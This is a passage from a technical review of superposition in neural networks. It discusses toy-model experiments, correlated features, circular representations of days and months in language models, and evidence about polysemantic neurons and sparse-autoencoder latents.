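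The guarantees for typical inputs also assume that feature directions are random and independent of which features are active together. If features co-occur, there is no reason to expect training to produce such directions.

### Changing superposition while the data stay the same

If sparsity alone determined superposition, networks trained on the same data would show the same amount of it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which shares two authors with the three-author paper *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested how much a training setting could change that amount. Its toy data had 1,000 features, with the frequency of the feature ranked i proportional to 1/i^α. On average one feature was active at a time, and the networks had between 10 and 100 dimensions.

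The researchers varied weight decay from −1 to 1 and α from 0 to 2. Weight decay normally shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, but in their version negative values pull every feature's direction towards length 1. Feature directions ended up with lengths near 0 or near 1, so the researchers could count how many features each network represented.

Networks represented nearly all the features along overlapping directions when decay was negative, but only about as many features as they had dimensions when decay was sufficiently positive. This held whether the feature frequencies were equal or very unequal. In a larger experiment with 10,240 features, a decay of 0.1 kept the number of represented features close to the number of dimensions.

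The negative half of this range is weak evidence about ordinary training, because a rule that pushes every direction towards length 1 almost guarantees that every feature gets a direction. The positive half is more informative, because there a common form of weight decay largely prevented superposition even though the data were sparse, the features outnumbered the dimensions, and superposition would have given a lower reconstruction loss. Like the penalty on hidden activations that Elhage and colleagues described, this is a counterexample to the claim that any network trained on sparse features will represent them in superposition.

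We can't infer from this that a language model with a weight decay of 0.1 avoids superposition. At each step, the weights shrink in proportion to the decay multiplied by the learning rate, so the same decay can have quite different effects in different training runs. The effect also depends on the loss, and the toy networks minimised squared reconstruction error, whereas a language model minimises its error in predicting the next token.

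The experiments also suggested a way to recognise superposition from how a network's loss shrinks as m grows. When a network represents few features, its loss comes mostly from those it leaves out. The loss then depends on how quickly frequencies fall with rank, and for α above 1 it shrinks roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When a network represents all the features, the loss comes from their overlaps, whose average square is about 1/m, so the loss shrinks roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. In the larger experiment, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and linearly, respectively. The exponent rose clearly above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

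### The test on output heads

The researchers then looked for the same signs in four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They examined the output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's row with the model's final vector. The researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction, a mapping they call "naive".

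*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports three results that match the toy networks with strong superposition. Every token's row had a length above zero, although there were many more tokens than dimensions. After the researchers scaled the rows to length 1, their average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, with considerable scatter. The models' losses on four collections of text also fell with width as

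L = C/m^a + L₀,

with a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Here C and a are the same for all the models, while L₀ is a separate constant for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, which lies in the range where strongly superposed toy networks have a loss proportional to 1/m.

Every row of the head has some length, but this is weak evidence about what the model learned. A language model has to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, so its designers give every token a row. They choose the vocabulary size and the model's width before training, so the head would have more rows than dimensions whatever the statistics of the text. The definition of superposition also requires that a feature's value can be recovered from the final vector, and the length of a row does not show that it can.

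The overlaps are hardly more informative. Random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an untrained output head with random rows would pass the same test. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, even the best possible arrangement would have an average only about 8 per cent lower. The spread of the overlaps is a better test. In the toy networks, training mostly made overlaps more even than chance would. If trained output heads differed from random ones in the same way, that would be evidence that training had arranged the rows, though it would not show that sparsity was the reason.

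Tokens are also unusual features because only one comes next. The head has to rank the candidates, whereas the residual stream may need to keep a hundred properties of the text readable at once. The crowding in the million-feature example came from those hundred active features, and overlaps between token rows contain no information about k.

This leaves the loss exponent, which was measured on trained models and could have come out differently. It is below 1 by a little more than twice its stated uncertainty. The researchers also estimated an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which were trained to study how loss depends on size. They combined the known relation between loss and parameter count with the relation between parameter count and width. Both figures are close to the toy model's prediction.

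But wider language models are also deeper and have more parameters, so a relation between loss and width may not be caused by width. The researchers accept that part of the loss must come from the processing in the layers. They argue that well-designed models balance this part against the loss from representation, so both would shrink at a similar rate. If so, the exponent can't show how much of the loss comes from overlapping features. They also cite an earlier model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors. Averaging those errors gives a loss proportional to 1/width without any superposition. The researchers consider this explanation less relevant to language models because it applies to networks that have more parameters than they need.

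Treating tokens as features affects this evidence too. By the researchers' formula, a network *without* superposition would have an exponent of 0.9 if feature frequencies fell with rank as 1/i^1.9. They exclude this case because token frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, but nobody knows whether the frequencies of a model's other features do.

If tokens were the only features that mattered, the loss due to limited width should disappear once a model had as many dimensions as tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers make this prediction but add that the vocabulary size may only be a lower limit on the number of independent things in language, in which case the loss could keep falling beyond that point. A continued decline would be evidence against the simple mapping but not against superposition.

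They did not study why language models would be in strong superposition. They suggest that sparse features favour it, since a sentence contains far fewer words than the vocabulary. They also suggest that the training loss or the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, may contribute. Training language models of the same width on the same text with different amounts of weight decay could separate these causes. The output head would be a poor place to look for the difference because it has a row for every token regardless.

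## What changes when features occur together

Features of text often occur together, as "Noriega" and "Panama" do in news articles. The toy calculation assumes that features are independent, so two features that each occur with probability p occur together with probability p². Without that assumption, the case for sharing a dimension depends on both how rare the features are and how often they occur together.

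### Two features that coincide

Take two on-off features again, each equal to 1 with probability p, and a network with a single number to store both. Let q be the probability that both are on. If the features are independent, q is p², but if they are dependent, q can be as low as 0 (for rare features) or as high as p.

Storing the features as opposites still fails only when both are active, so the expected squared error is now 2q. Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as 0 costs p, as before. Storing them as opposites is better when

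2q < p, or q < p/2.

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is active when the other is, so the condition requires each feature to be absent in more than half of the cases where the other is present. Two features that always occur together have q = p and fail this condition, even if they are active on only one token in a million. If one feature is rarer than the other, the network would drop the rarer one, so the more common one must be absent in more than half of the cases where the rarer one is present. A rare feature that is independent of a common one fails this condition if the common one is active on most tokens.

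When two features usually occur together, a third arrangement works better than either of these. The network stores both features along the same direction, with h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and outputs their average for each. This is correct when both are active and when neither is. When only one is active, both outputs are 1/2, so the squared error is 1/2. Exactly one feature is active with probability 2(p − q), so the expected squared error is p − q. The table shows the expected squared error of all three arrangements for features that are each active 1 per cent of the time.

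| How often one feature is active when the other is | Store as opposites | Keep one, report the other as 0 | Store along the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 33% | 0.0067 | 0.01 | 0.0067 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Always | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Opposite directions are best when q/p is below 1/3, and a common direction is best above that. If active values are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 4/7 instead. Both thresholds are the same for independent features, where q/p equals p.

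A model can store both features along one direction even when they are not rare. If their correlation is ρ, a linear readout of the sum explains (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance, whatever the value of p. At a correlation of 0.9, it explains 95 per cent without a ReLU. The readout still doesn't show which feature is active when only one is, but this seldom happens, so the readout explains most of the variance.

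Rarity therefore supports the toy model's explanation only for features that also seldom occur together. However, a network with many features can learn to share dimensions among those that rarely coincide. For example, it could represent "Noriega" as the opposite direction to "guitar" rather than to "Panama", which often appears in the same text as "Noriega".

### Correlated features in the toy model

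Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on two kinds of dependent features. A single random draw determined whether the features in a correlated set were all active or all zero, but their values when active were independent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the trained networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. Each feature then had to overlap with a member of the other pair, which was active independently of it. With two anti-correlated pairs, the networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, where they did not interfere because they were never active together. We would expect both results from the condition on q.

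Three correlated pairs of features have less room in two dimensions, and the networks usually placed the members of each pair side by side, so that the six directions formed a hexagon. Six independent features did not produce this arrangement. Side-by-side features interfere positively, which harms features that are active together less than cancelling would.

A larger network with ten dimensions represented two sets of ten correlated features. The features within each set ended up nearly orthogonal, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. When only one set was active, there was hardly any interference, even though the network stored twice as many features as it had dimensions. A language model might similarly represent the features of one topic in nearly orthogonal directions that overlap with those of other topics. This would be harder than in the toy model, because many features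 belong to several topics and would have to be orthogonal to different features in each.

When features became more common, the network stopped representing the two features in a pair separately. Elhage and colleagues varied p for three correlated pairs in two dimensions. Below about p = 0.05, the network represented all six features. Between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, one pair collapsed onto a single direction, and by 0.25 all three had. For a collapsed pair a and b, the network stored only the principal component (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference between them. If the two always occur together, with values uniform between 0 and 1, storing only their sum gives an expected squared error of only p/12, compared with p/3 for dropping one of them.

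On the densest data, the network's solution was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Elhage and colleagues suggested that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition. Their correlated sets were small and artificial, so the results don't show which strategy would dominate on text.

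### Words that help to rebuild each other

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data with the co-occurrence patterns of real text. The word-presence data described earlier came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and covered the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop-words and prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words appear in a block of 20 records (lines or paragraphs). There were about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The network compresses each list f into m numbers and reconstructs it in exactly the same way as the toy model.

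They also trained a version without the ReLU. With independent, equally frequent features, as we saw earlier, such a linear network gains nothing from sharing dimensions. Correlation changes this because the data no longer vary equally in every direction. The best linear network projects the data onto the m directions of greatest variance. If the data happen to lie entirely within those m directions, it rebuilds every feature perfectly, even when there are many more than m of them. With each feature measured from its average, the interference in the reading of feature i must then equal

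Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ.

The feature's own direction supplies a fraction ‖wᵢ‖² of the correct reading, and the other features supply the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In the simplest case, the two features that always occur together each have ‖wᵢ‖² = 1/2, so half of each feature's reading comes from its own activity and half from its partner's.

Some harmful interference remains because real text fits only roughly into m directions. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it, so one network can use both mechanisms.

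Narrow layers and weight decay both push a network towards constructive interference. A narrow layer leaves no room to separate features that could reinforce each other, and weight decay penalises large weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features represented. For a projection onto m directions, they add up to only m. Storing 4,000 words in 800 dimensions would take a total of about 4,000 by filtering and 800 by projection. Enough weight decay largely prevented superposition in the scaling experiments described in the previous section, where features occurred independently, but correlated features let a network share dimensions with smaller weights.

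In a small experiment with 12 artificial features, the way the ReLU network arranged them depended on its width. The features formed a cycle, like the months, in which neighbours tended to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed them in a circle, as the linear network did. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

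In the text networks, words with related meanings, such as verbs, proper names and sports, formed clear clusters at a width of m = 200. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. As the layer widened further, the months became almost orthogonal to each other, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. This matches the earlier toy experiments, where correlated features overlapped only when there was too little room to separate them.

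Clusters are poor evidence that a network has stored the individual words. Even words with an R² below 0.3 (less than 30 per cent of their variance recovered) fell into sensible clusters. The network had learned roughly which cluster such a word belonged to, but could not reliably recover whether the word was present.

### Months, "Beatles" and the 800-dimensional network

In WikiText, "January" appears in the same passage with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the twelve months in the raw data, the first two components arranged them in a circle. A ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions also learned directions for the months that formed a circle. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together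 nearly cancelled out.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, meaning that the features overlap but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover them. But a linear decoder can separate any twelve linearly independent directions, however much they overlap, and twelve such directions easily fit in 1,000 dimensions. The high R² therefore mainly shows that the other 9,988 words hardly interfere with the months, not that the months save any space by overlapping.

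"Beatles" is a better example of features helping each other. When it was the only word present, the network's output for it was close to zero. On real passages, the R² for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members was above 0.5. In 81 per cent of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the context brought the output closer to the correct value than the word alone did. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false output. For the air-pressure unit "mbar", context improved the output in every sample containing the word.

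This makes the network less reliable in unusual contexts. If a passage mentions the Beatles but nothing else about music, the network has few cues and may miss the word. It has stored something closer to "this passage is about the Beatles" than to "this passage contains the word 'Beatles'".

Prieto and colleagues then sorted the words of a network with m = 800 by the kind of decoder each one needed, using a threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 presumably could not be read with either.

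These numbers support the original toy account more than the emphasis on constructive interference might suggest. The 522 linearly readable words could each have had their own dimension out of the 800, without any help from correlation. The network stored more than five words per dimension only because it also stored 4,073 words that needed a nonlinear decoder, as the toy account would predict. Context may also help with many of those words, as it does with "Beatles", but the filtering is still necessary.

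### Passages are not tokens

These samples cover whole passages, but a language model computes a separate vector for each token. Co-occurrence depends on the length of the window. "January" and "February" often share a passage, but a single token can't be both. With longer passages, more words were active in each sample, fewer principal components could describe the data, and a linear decoder could account for more of the network's output. A block of 20 records therefore favours constructive interference more than a single line would.

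Removing the stop-words probably has a similar effect. Words such as "the" and "of" appear in passages on any subject, so they are of little use for predicting the other words in a passage. The remaining words are more closely tied to topics.

Passage-level co-occurrence may still matter in a language model because the residual stream can carry information forward from earlier tokens. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to output, at every position, the set of all words that had appeared so far, and again found semantic clusters and a circle of months. However, this task requires each vector to represent many words of the passage at once, which next-token prediction may not require.

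### The order of the days

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes a systematic search that found similar shapes in trained language models. The researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the reconstructions. Days of the week and months each lay on a circle in the right order in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, as did years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

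They proposed treating such a circle as one two-dimensional feature if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Superposition would then mean that many sparse, low-dimensional features occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, instead of each feature having a single direction. On their measures of irreducibility, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups from GPT-2. They found few other clear examples and could not say whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

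The original account has trouble explaining the order of the days. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. When features are equally frequent and coincide equally often, the toy model's loss is the same for all 360, so the model could predict a heptagon, but not that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

This suggests a broader objection, that the superposition hypothesis does not cover how features are arranged. Suppose we had a complete list of a layer's features, with their meanings and a record of when each was active. We could build a substitute layer by assigning the features to any set of nearly orthogonal directions. It would contain the same features as the original, but the days would no longer be in order, and later layers that relied on the order would fail. On this view, superposition explains how many features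 fit into a layer but leaves out information that the model uses.

Attributing the order to correlations does not explain it. The inner products between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement up to a rotation, so an account of superposition that includes them describes the arrangement completely. But a table of those inner products already contains the structure that we wanted to explain.

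The WikiText results provide a better reply, because there the inner products follow from something simpler. The network was not given the order of the months, but learned it from which months appear in the same passages and from the pressure to compress. This undermines the version of the hypothesis in which only the total amount of interference matters, regardless of which features cause it. The more general idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions still holds.

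*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference occurs between related features whose arrangement is meaningful, such as the days of the week. The paper's mathematical tools identify which features share a subspace and how they are arranged in it, but the arrangement may not show why they share it. In the paper's main example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle because of the rules of the game, but three independent features in the original toy model can form the same triangle just because it saves space.

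### Circles without co-occurrence

A network can also arrange items in a circle when no two of them tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add two integers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. No pair of integers appeared more than once in the training and validation data combined, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to learn. The integers' learned vectors still lay on circles when projected onto suitable directions.

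The circles came from the task, because remainders repeat like the hours on a clock and the network could calculate them from the sines and cosines of angles. These quantities are value-coding features, like the coordinates that the city network learned. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions reduced accuracy from 100 to 94 per cent, and removing only those directions reduced it to 3 per cent. A plane in which 113 integers form a circle holds only two quantities, a sine and a cosine, which need no superposition, although a plot of it may look like 113 features sharing the plane.

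Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of circle by checking whether the arrangement of the items matches how they co-occur. This works for their artificial tasks but is harder to apply to days and months, which co-occur in calendar order and are also used in calendar arithmetic.

The models use these circles for arithmetic. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved a day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that day.

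GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, which is about what guessing would give. Its circles therefore probably did not form for this arithmetic, although they could help with other predictions. They could plausibly come from co-occurrence, and larger models might first learn a circle from word statistics and then use it for arithmetic.

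### Seven days with nothing in between

If the circle of days represented a continuous value, such as time within the week, the points between two days should also mean something. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's point towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea more closely in Llama-3.1-8B and ran additional checks in two other models.

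The same shifts appeared, but they were small. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the difference between late and early times, a direction off the circle, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely separately from the circle.

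Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave as seven discrete states. This counts against a continuous value but doesn't rule out value-coding in general, because the integers in the addition task also occupy separate points on a circle.

Another of their experiments gives evidence on whether two days can be active together. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" mention two days. If both were active features, the vector should point between their directions. Instead, the vectors at the final full stop mostly lay near the direction of one day or the other, and were closer to the centre when the sentence favoured neither. At least in the plane that Gupta and colleagues examined, the model seems to represent one day at a time, even when the text contains two.

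Constructive interference is an incomplete explanation of the circle in language models. "December" can help to rebuild "Christmas" only if both are active in the same vector, so Monday can't help to rebuild Tuesday if only one day is active at a time. Co-occurrence could still shape the circle in another way. Words that appear in similar contexts lead to similar predictions, so they may acquire similar directions. Prieto and colleagues note that older methods for learning word vectors, such as Word2Vec, implicitly compress a table of word co-occurrences.

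### An amendment to the toy account

Correlation between features contradicts only a simplified version of the toy account, in which interference is always noise and rarity alone determines whether features share dimensions. The network trained on WikiText still relied on a nonlinear decoder for most of the words it stored, and correlated features moved apart when the layer had enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had also found positive interference and collapsed pairs in their own experiments.

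Correlation between features weakens the inference from sparse language to superposition. Correlated features can share dimensions even if they occur often, so we can't conclude from overlapping directions in a language model that sparsity caused the overlap. The clusters of related features in real models look more like a result of correlation, because sparsity alone wouldn't lead a network to place related features close together.

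Correlation also affects how many features we need to explain. If m numbers determine the values of n features exactly, we can describe the layer with or without superposition, as we could with the binary code for a million people. Correlations in real text are imperfect, so its features fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

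To apply the condition q < p/2 to a language model, researchers would have to measure how often its features are active in the same vector. Counting how often they occur in the same passage isn't enough. The features for two months may occur together in thousands of passages, which would suggest a large q, but never be active on the same token. In that case q is zero, and representing them as opposite directions would add no error.

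## Whether real neurons carry many features, and why

The last step of the argument from sparse language predicts that many neurons in an MLP layer carry several unrelated features. Researchers have found many neurons that respond to unrelated things. It is harder to show that they do so *because* the layer stores more features than it has neurons.

### What superposition predicts about neurons

Elhage and colleagues examined a small network with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron tended to represent one feature, and as features became rarer, more neurons represented several. When each feature was active on 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, the network represented eight features, and all five neurons represented more than one. At 4 per cent and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair,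 each neuron represents four features.

The superposition hypothesis predicts that a decoder can recover more than m features from an MLP layer with m neurons, along overlapping directions. It also predicts that rare or unimportant features share neurons more than common or important ones do.

Several findings would count against this prediction. The layer might have m or fewer directions that account for everything later layers read from it. Features that differ in the text might produce indistinguishable activations. Common features might share neurons as much as rare ones do, or sharing might stay the same when researchers train wider layers on the same text. A few clean neurons would not count against the prediction, since the toy network has those too.

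### Few neurons have a short description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), one of the largest surveys of single neurons, used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL from examples of text that activated it. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Of about 307,000 neurons, 5,203 (1.7 per cent) had descriptions that captured more than half of the variance in their activity.

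Mixed neurons should score low, because a short description can't list many unrelated triggers. But a neuron could also score low because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the neuron responds to one property that is hard to put into words. The survey therefore doesn't show that the other 98 per cent of neurons are mixed.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can lead to the opposite mistake, because many mixed neurons look clean until one also examines their weaker activations. Shi and colleagues also report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as in those for trained neurons. Coherent top examples are therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit.

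Some tests count neurons as polysemantic too easily. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the overlap between positive and negative film reviews from the IMDB dataset was more than 60 per cent, but two random selections of 30 per cent would share about 30 per cent of their members. The test would also count a neuron that responds to film reviews in general as polysemantic.

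### Compound words in early layers, contexts in middle layers

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from features instead of neurons. They labelled more than 100 properties of text, such as the programming language of a file, a token's part of speech and the occupation of a person. For each property, they trained classifiers on the MLP activations of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each classifier to at most k neurons. If one neuron detects a property about as well as a large group does, the property may have a dedicated neuron, but the information is probably spread over several neurons if accuracy keeps rising with k.

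The type of error also matters. A neuron that fires on nearly all French text but also on much other text has high recall and low precision. It could represent several features or one broader feature, such as text in any Romance language. A neuron with high precision and low recall might represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

In the early layers, many neurons each responded to a large collection of unrelated word sequences. A small combination of these neurons identified a compound such as "social security", though no single neuron did. The first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers also appeared to use much more superposition than the rest, judging by their large input weights and negative biases, which are typical of toy networks whose features share neurons. The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as Python code. Gurnee and colleagues caution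 that their method can't rule out that such a neuron responds to anything else.

This is roughly the predicted pattern, because any one compound is much rarer than Python code. But the compounds were in early layers and the contexts in middle layers, so the two groups differ in more than frequency. Comparing rare and common features of the same kind in the same layer would be a better test. The hundred or so labelled features are also far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so the claim that features outnumber neurons depends on the many compounds that Gurnee and colleagues did not test individually.

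Comparing the seven models also gives a rough test of the effect of width. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, as the toy account predicts for a fixed set of features, though many features showed no clear trend. The set of features also changed with model size, since some features had dedicated neurons only in larger models and others split into finer ones. Larger models therefore seem to use some of their extra neurons for new features, which makes it hard to predict whether a wider layer should have less sharing overall.

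### Thousands of latents from 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of different sizes on its MLP activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents. Excluding 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million left 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

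One of the researchers then scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. He judged 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, across 162 neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median range for latents scored 12, on a scale where anything above about 8 seemed quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude used a description of each unit to predict which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

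One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. No neuron is this specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and is also the best match for a latent that detects Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues remark that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron, since a text is rarely in two languages at once. This fits the condition that features should share a dimension only if they are rarely active together.

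The neuron could instead represent a single feature, "this text is not in English". A single-feature explanation is much less plausible for another neuron in the same model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The comparison shows that latents are clearer than neurons, but a rotated code with 512 features or fewer would give the same result. The latents support superposition only if more than 512 of them are separate features, and their number alone can't show this because Bricken and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary. For example, one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics. If a model represented 100 words and 100 contexts separately, it would use only 200 features, but an SAE could still describe it with up to 10,000 latents,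 one for each combination of word and context.

Other results suggest that the latents describe something the model learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, the SAE produced many latents for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. In a second transformer, trained from different starting weights, a latent for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 with the original one. Removing the Arabic latent from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The model evidently represents Arabic along a direction that no single neuron matches, though it is unclear how many such directions exist.

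### Circuits that need few neurons

Many researchers concluded from such comparisons that neurons are the wrong unit for tracing a model's computations. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

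This result conflicts less with superposition than it may seem to. It shows how many neurons one behaviour needs, but superposition is about how many features each neuron serves. In the toy network with five neurons, each feature needed only two neurons, yet every neuron served more than one feature. The 100 neurons could likewise take part in many other behaviours. If they did little on text where agreement doesn't matter, that would be evidence against sharing.

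The result does undermine the assumption that a feature in superposition must be spread over a large part of a layer. It also makes it less obvious that SAEs are necessary. But SAE latents are imperfect estimates of a model's features, so neurons could be as sparse as latents without being the features.

### Rival explanations

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs for reasons that don't require more features than neurons.

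| Explanation | Separately recoverable features in a layer of m neurons | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More than m | More sharing as features become rarer or the layer narrower |
| Chance overlap during training | Possibly m or fewer | Mixed neurons in layers that have neurons to spare |
| Rotated directions | m or fewer | A rotation of the layer that separates all its features |
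| Grouping to predict the next token | m or fewer | No decoder can separate the features that share a neuron |
| Features that span several dimensions | Fewer than a count of their values suggests | The inputs that activate a neuron are neighbours on a curve or surface |
| Features that researchers describe wrongly | Depends on the correct description | One description that covers all the inputs |

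Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained model. Several explanations can be true at once. Sparsity also makes some explanations other than superposition more likely, so showing that rare features lead to mixed neurons would not show that they lead to superposition.

### Chance overlap with neurons to spare

Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature matches some neurons slightly better than others. Training can strengthen the best match until only that neuron represents the feature. If two unrelated features have the same best match, that neuron may end up representing both, even though other neurons are free. *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a version of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, a penalty on hidden activity, and exactly one active feature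 per input.

With m neurons, two features have the same best match with probability 1/m. In half of these cases they push the neuron in the same direction, so they interfere and one or both of them lose it. In the other half they push it in opposite directions, and the ReLU on the output can tell them apart. Because this arrangement causes no error, training has no reason to undo it. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

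(n²/2) · (1/m) · (1/2) = n²/4m.

The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed this formula fairly closely.

| Neurons, m | Mixed neurons predicted for 256 features | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

The expected number of mixed neurons falls slowly as the layer widens. With 256 features, it reaches one only at about 16,000 neurons. A layer can therefore have mixed neurons even when most of its neurons are unused, which we would not expect from the capacity argument.

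By the same formula, at most a quarter of the neurons mix features by chance in a layer that has at least one neuron per feature. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' transformer was uninterpretable, so chance seems too weak to account for most of its uninterpretable neurons. But the comparison is loose because the formula describes one toy network. In that network, the sign of a neuron's activity shows which of two features is present. This can't happen with a ReLU neuron in an MLP layer because its output is never negative. The post suggests that features from different contexts could share a neuron instead, with the context indicating which one is present. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by Lecomte et al., identifies noise in the neurons as another cause of the same mixing.

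A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on two features never being active together, and predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The author who replied agreed that the result depends on this, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. If he is right, sparse language helps produce mixed neurons here too, because the training data rarely contains the inputs that would push features onto separate neurons, whether or not the layer has enough neurons for them.

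The post suggests that one could identify such neurons by duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If the overlap was accidental, each copy might take over one of the features. In a crowded layer, the copies might instead make room for features that the network had left out. The post doesn't report any test of this.

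### Grouping rare features to predict the next token

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removes superposition because a single active neuron can't represent a combination. To their surprise, individual neurons could still be polysemantic, so neurons can also become mixed without superposition.

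They explain this with an example that has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but spreads its prediction over three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always spreads its prediction over two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives better predictions even though the model can no longer distinguish A from B.

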